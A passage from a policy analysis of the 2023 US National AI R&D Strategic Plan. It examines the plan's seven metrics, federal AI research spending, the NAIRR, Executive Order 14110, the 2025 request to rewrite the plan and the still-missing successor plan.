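Companies had submitted 78 applications by early July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had not publicly named any winners by 27 August. By 17 November the department had chosen the first 33 packages, and it planned to take applications for specific export opportunities from 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

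The programme does not require joint research. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists the selection criteria, which cover compliance with the programme's rules, the order's policy goals, national security and cybersecurity. Successful companies may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing. A foreign university could benefit from better access to American models, but it would be a customer rather than a research partner.

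Even as export policy, the programme may achieve less than it appears to. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The selection of 33 packages does not answer that objection, because the Commerce Department would still have to show that federal help made some of the sales possible.

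Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, is closer to Strategy 9. At its second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. The Wilson Center lists the summit's topics as the security of AI infrastructure, supplies of minerals and chips, cooperation on data and infrastructure, and common standards. Data and standards were also part of Strategy 9, but joint research is not on the list. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department launched a trade programme in August to speed the movement of AI-related goods between allies.

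Joint research has a clearer place in the Technology Prosperity Deals, a series of non-binding agreements on science and technology. The United States signed the first with the United Kingdom in September 2025, and others with Japan and South Korea that October. The British deal includes plans for joint research on AI for medicine and fusion energy, and for cooperation between the two countries' AI testing institutes. The Japanese and Korean deals combine research cooperation with the promotion of AI exports. But the United States paused the British deal in December 2025 during a wider trade dispute. A research agreement that depends on trade talks is less secure than the jointly funded programme with Australia that Strategy 9 presented as a model.

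## Checking whether the plan was carried out

The 2023 update ends with seven metrics for judging how well agencies carried it out. The National Science and Technology Council called them an "initial set" that it might revise, and promised to include them in the progress reports that agencies write every three years. The council did not match the metrics to particular strategies, so the pairings in the table are approximate. Three of the metrics concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing, data and training for researchers.

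| Metric | Closest strategy |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI research and development | 1, and to some extent all the others |
| Investment in AI education and workforce development, including the number of scholarships, fellowships and traineeships | 7 |
| Number of programmes run by several agencies, including those with non-federal partners | 7 and 8 |
| Investment in a NAIRR | 5 |
| Number and diversity of active NAIRR users | 5 |
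| Number of data sets available through a NAIRR | 5 |
| Number of federally supported testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems) in a federal inventory | 5 and 6 |

All seven metrics count money, programmes, people, data sets or facilities. None is specific to human-AI collaboration, ethics, safety or international work, although the statute requires metrics for research on ethical and safety issues.

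None of the seven metrics measures research results. An agency could improve its score on the first metric by doubling its spending on AI safety research, even if it learned nothing from the research. If a small team worked out how much testing an AI system needs before release, none of the metrics would change. The council also set no baselines or targets, so no value of any metric would count as failure.

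### Research spending

The first metric has the best public data, but even those data are hard to interpret. Agencies report "core" AI research, where AI is the main purpose, separately from AI work inside other programmes, such as robotics or the analysis of health data. The table combines figures from NITRD's online spending dashboard with later figures from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress. Both sets include supplemental funds where agencies reported them.

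| Fiscal year | Source | Core AI ($bn) | AI in other programmes ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, actual | Dashboard | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 2024, enacted | Dashboard | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 2025, requested | Dashboard | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 2024, actual | Supplement | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 2025, estimated | Supplement | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 2026, requested | Supplement | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

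The two sources differ by $0.9 billion for 2024, the first full fiscal year after the plan came out. Spending that year fell by 6% from 2023 according to the dashboard figure, but rose by 22% according to the supplement's.

Defence research probably explains most of this gap. NITRD says the dashboard covers nondefence research, although it includes some Pentagon offices. Without the Pentagon's share, the supplement's total for 2024 would be about $3.1 billion, close to the dashboard's. Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service, described a similar problem with the 2023 edition of the supplement, the first to include all unclassified defence programmes.

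In the supplement's own series, spending rose by about 7% from 2024 to 2025. The Trump administration then requested a third less for 2026. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation accounted for about two-thirds of the proposed reduction. Congress can appropriate more than the president requests, and the council notes that actual spending on high-priority research tends to exceed the request.

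The council describes the 2026 request as a "targeted" strategy that would reduce duplication. If the council is right, the country could get better research for less money, but the first metric would show only the funding cut. The tables also sort spending by agency and technical field instead of by strategy, so readers cannot tell from them how much went to ethics or safety.

There is less data on the second metric. The supplement lists AI-related spending within computing education programmes at $51 million in 2024, an estimated $68 million in 2025 and a requested $43 million for 2026. These figures exclude scholarships, fellowships and any training that agencies fund as part of core AI research.

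The third metric can miss large changes. Five agencies jointly fund the National AI Research Institutes, a network of research centres led by the National Science Foundation. According to NITRD, their combined funding for the institutes fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024, but a count of multi-agency programmes would have stayed the same.

### Users, projects and audits

The NAIRR has produced the most visible change. By August 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to National Science Foundation figures that the Wilson Center reported. The teams and students came from every state, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors had supplied resources.

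That is substantial growth for something the 2023 update still described as "a concept". But the plan's metric is the number and diversity of *active* users, and a running total includes people who have stopped using the resource. Location is also just one aspect of users' diversity.

The National Science and Technology Council's July 2024 progress report was the first chance to report on all seven metrics. It has one chart, which shows spending, and one table, which shows which of 21 agencies made "some level of effort" under each strategy. The table marks 11 agencies for safety and security and 11 for standards and benchmarks, the fewest for any strategy, compared with 18 for long-term research. The rest of the report gives examples of agencies' work and is not meant to be exhaustive.

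Some of the examples include results. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, supported an AI system that warns landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway. The system made no errors in eight test flights. This is encouraging, but if each flight counts as one independent trial, the true error rate could still be as high as 31% per flight, at 95% confidence.

Other examples cannot be effects of the plan. Under Strategy 4, the progress report lists a request for comments on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which received 1,476 responses. The agency had published that request in April 2023, a month before the plan came out.

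In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, but these concerned the agencies' own use and management of AI, such as whether they keep accurate lists of their AI systems. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 government-wide AI requirements but did not assess whether agencies had followed the research plan.

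### Why the figures cannot show the plan's effect

Even if all seven metrics had risen sharply, the plan might have contributed little to the increase. ChatGPT had already made AI a priority for researchers and politicians. The White House sent Congress its 2024 budget request in March 2023, two months before it released the plan. Work towards the NAIRR began under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and an executive order later required a pilot.

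The nine strategies are broad enough to cover almost any AI research, so an agency could appear to have responded by listing a project it was already running under one of them. The council described the 2024 progress report as evidence of a "comprehensive response" to the plan, but it also praised the continuity of federal AI research across administrations. If the research largely continued as before, the plan can't have changed it much.

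A better test would compare topics the drafters added in 2023 with topics they removed. For example, they added research on tampering with the software tools that most AI developers share, and removed research on how a system could learn what its users value. If the plan steered federal research, grants on the first topic should have grown faster than grants on the second. Researchers' own interests would still complicate the comparison, but it would be more informative than total spending. The government's public repository of AI research programmes, which the council named as a source for its evaluation, could provide some of the data.

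### How people received the plan

Most early coverage seems to have summarised the plan instead of assessing it. Inside Tech Media, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, covered it together with OSTP's new request for comments.

The 2023 update kept all eight of the 2019 strategies but replaced much of the text under Strategies 3 and 4. The Register, a technology news site, said that little had changed, which is a fair description of the headings but less so of the text under those two strategies.

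Civil rights groups paid more attention to the rules they wanted than to the research plan. The Leadership Conference viewed the plan favourably, but as one of several federal efforts on AI. Detailed assessments by AI safety groups are hard to find. These groups had little to assess, since the plan had only one paragraph on existential risk and did not bind any company.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

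President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It contained more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to GAO, and many of them overlapped with the plan:

- The National Science Foundation had to launch a pilot of the NAIRR, which fits Strategy 5.
- The Department of Energy had to expand partnerships that use its computers and testbeds to build foundation models, meaning large models that others can adapt to many tasks. In February 2024 it invited research proposals on such models for science.
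- Agencies had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electric grid. Nine submitted assessments, which the progress report lists under Strategy 4.
- The State Department had to produce a Global AI Research Agenda, which fits Strategy 9.

The order assigned each task to a specific agency, usually with a deadline, while the plan described research that agencies in general should support. So if an agency did something after October 2023 that both documents called for, the order is the more likely cause. The progress report makes their effects harder to separate because it places boxes about the order's tasks among the examples of progress on the plan.

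President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new AI action plan and told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. The 2023 update was outside that review, since OSTP had released it five months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

Neither of Trump's orders withdrew the plan, and no later document appears to have done so formally. The plan itself did not require agencies to perform any tasks, so withdrawing it would not have released them from any, as revoking an order can. Its influence depended on whether officials used it when they wrote budgets and calls for proposals, and a new administration could end that influence by ignoring the plan. The National AI Initiative Act, which requires the government to have a plan, remained in force.

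### The request to rewrite the plan

On 29 April 2025, NITRD asked the public how "the previous administration's" plan "can be rewritten" to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. It accepted comments until 29 May. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* contains 333 responses, compared with just over 60 in 2022.

The request gave 12 examples of research the government could prioritise and invited ideas for partnerships with industry and universities. The table compares the examples with the nine strategies and with the priorities for AI research in the May 2026 budget supplement.

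| 2023 strategy | Closest match in the April 2025 request | Closest match in the May 2026 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Algorithms, hardware, reasoning and robots | Next-generation AI research |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Human-AI interaction | Human-AI collaboration to raise productivity |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | None | None |
| 4. Safety and security | Security, reliability and robustness | Security and resilience |
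| 5. Shared data and environments | Infrastructure for AI researchers | Data sets, testbeds and training resources |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Standards | Standards, benchmarks and evaluation |
| 7. Workforce | Education that supports American workers | Education and workforce, in a separate category |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | New kinds of research partnership | Partnerships for US competitiveness |
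| 9. International collaboration | None | Covered briefly under partnerships |

The request also included subjects that had no strategy of their own in 2023, such as national security, cyberspace operations and government uses of AI. The list gave only examples, so it did not rule out ethics or international work. But an administration that wanted to keep Strategy 3 would probably have mentioned it.

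NITRD's reason for public funding could justify keeping that strategy. In its request, NITRD was particularly interested in research that companies are unlikely to pay for because it may not bring quick commercial returns. Research on whether AI harms people who are not a company's customers often fits that description. The 2023 update made a similar argument, calling for public research on problems that "other sectors will not address on their own".

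The 2026 supplement keeps much of the 2023 plan, including some of its wording. Both documents call for "advancing foundational AI capabilities such as perception, representation, learning" and reasoning. The 2023 summary of Strategy 1 also calls for making AI more reliable and managing the risks of generative AI. The supplement replaces this with a call to make AI "more efficient and robust" and drops the word "responsible" from a nearby phrase about innovation.

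The supplement covers technical safety more fully than ethics. Under security and resilience, it includes research on making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer. Its section on human-AI collaboration mentions reducing AI risks, along with protecting free speech and "American values", but the supplement's AI priorities do not include research on discrimination or fairness.

### The promised successor

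The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. CSET lists its authors as OSTP director Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The plan promised a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan led by OSTP. It also supported a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR, so both administrations backed one of the main projects in the 2023 update.

The new research plan was to prioritise three subjects:

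- interpretability, which means understanding why a model behaves as it does;
- control, which means keeping a system within the limits its operators set;
- robustness, which means making a system work reliably under unusual or hostile conditions.

The promise was more specific on these subjects than the 2023 plan's paragraph on long-term risk. Research on control could also bring back some of the 2019 plan's work on confining AI systems. So although the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order on safe AI, it proposed to give some technical safety research more prominence than Biden's research plan had.

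As of early December 2026, the new plan does not appear to have come out. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the plan was still due from OSTP. NITRD's page for the federal working group on AI research, which adopted the administration's term "Super Intelligence" that autumn, lists the 2025 request for comments but no resulting plan.

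The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, is not the missing document. A different law, the CHIPS and Science Act, required OSTP to produce it, and it covers national security technology in general.

The Wilson Center's August audit of the AI Action Plan does not mention the promised research plan. The center found that seven of the action plan's 103 recommendations had a completed public output, 54 had been partly carried out by the administration and nine were in progress. It could not verify the other 33. Before a January hearing, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) asked how OSTP was coordinating agencies' work on the action plan. In his testimony, Kratsios reduced the action plan to three headline priorities, which did not include the research plan: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting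 American technology.

OSTP's next update to the plan has been overdue since May 2026, when the three-year interval set by statute ended. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and the old plan does not expire without a replacement. The 2023 update therefore remains the latest national plan for AI research, although the current administration doesn't use it as a guide.

The administration has set research priorities through annual budget memos. The memo for fiscal year 2027 put AI and quantum computing first, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported in July that the government had promised $5 billion for AI even as Kratsios told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

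An annual memo can direct money faster than a strategic plan, but it is a poor substitute for one. An administration that relies on memos can change its priorities every year without meeting the requirements on ethics, safety, metrics and outside views that the statute sets for the plan.
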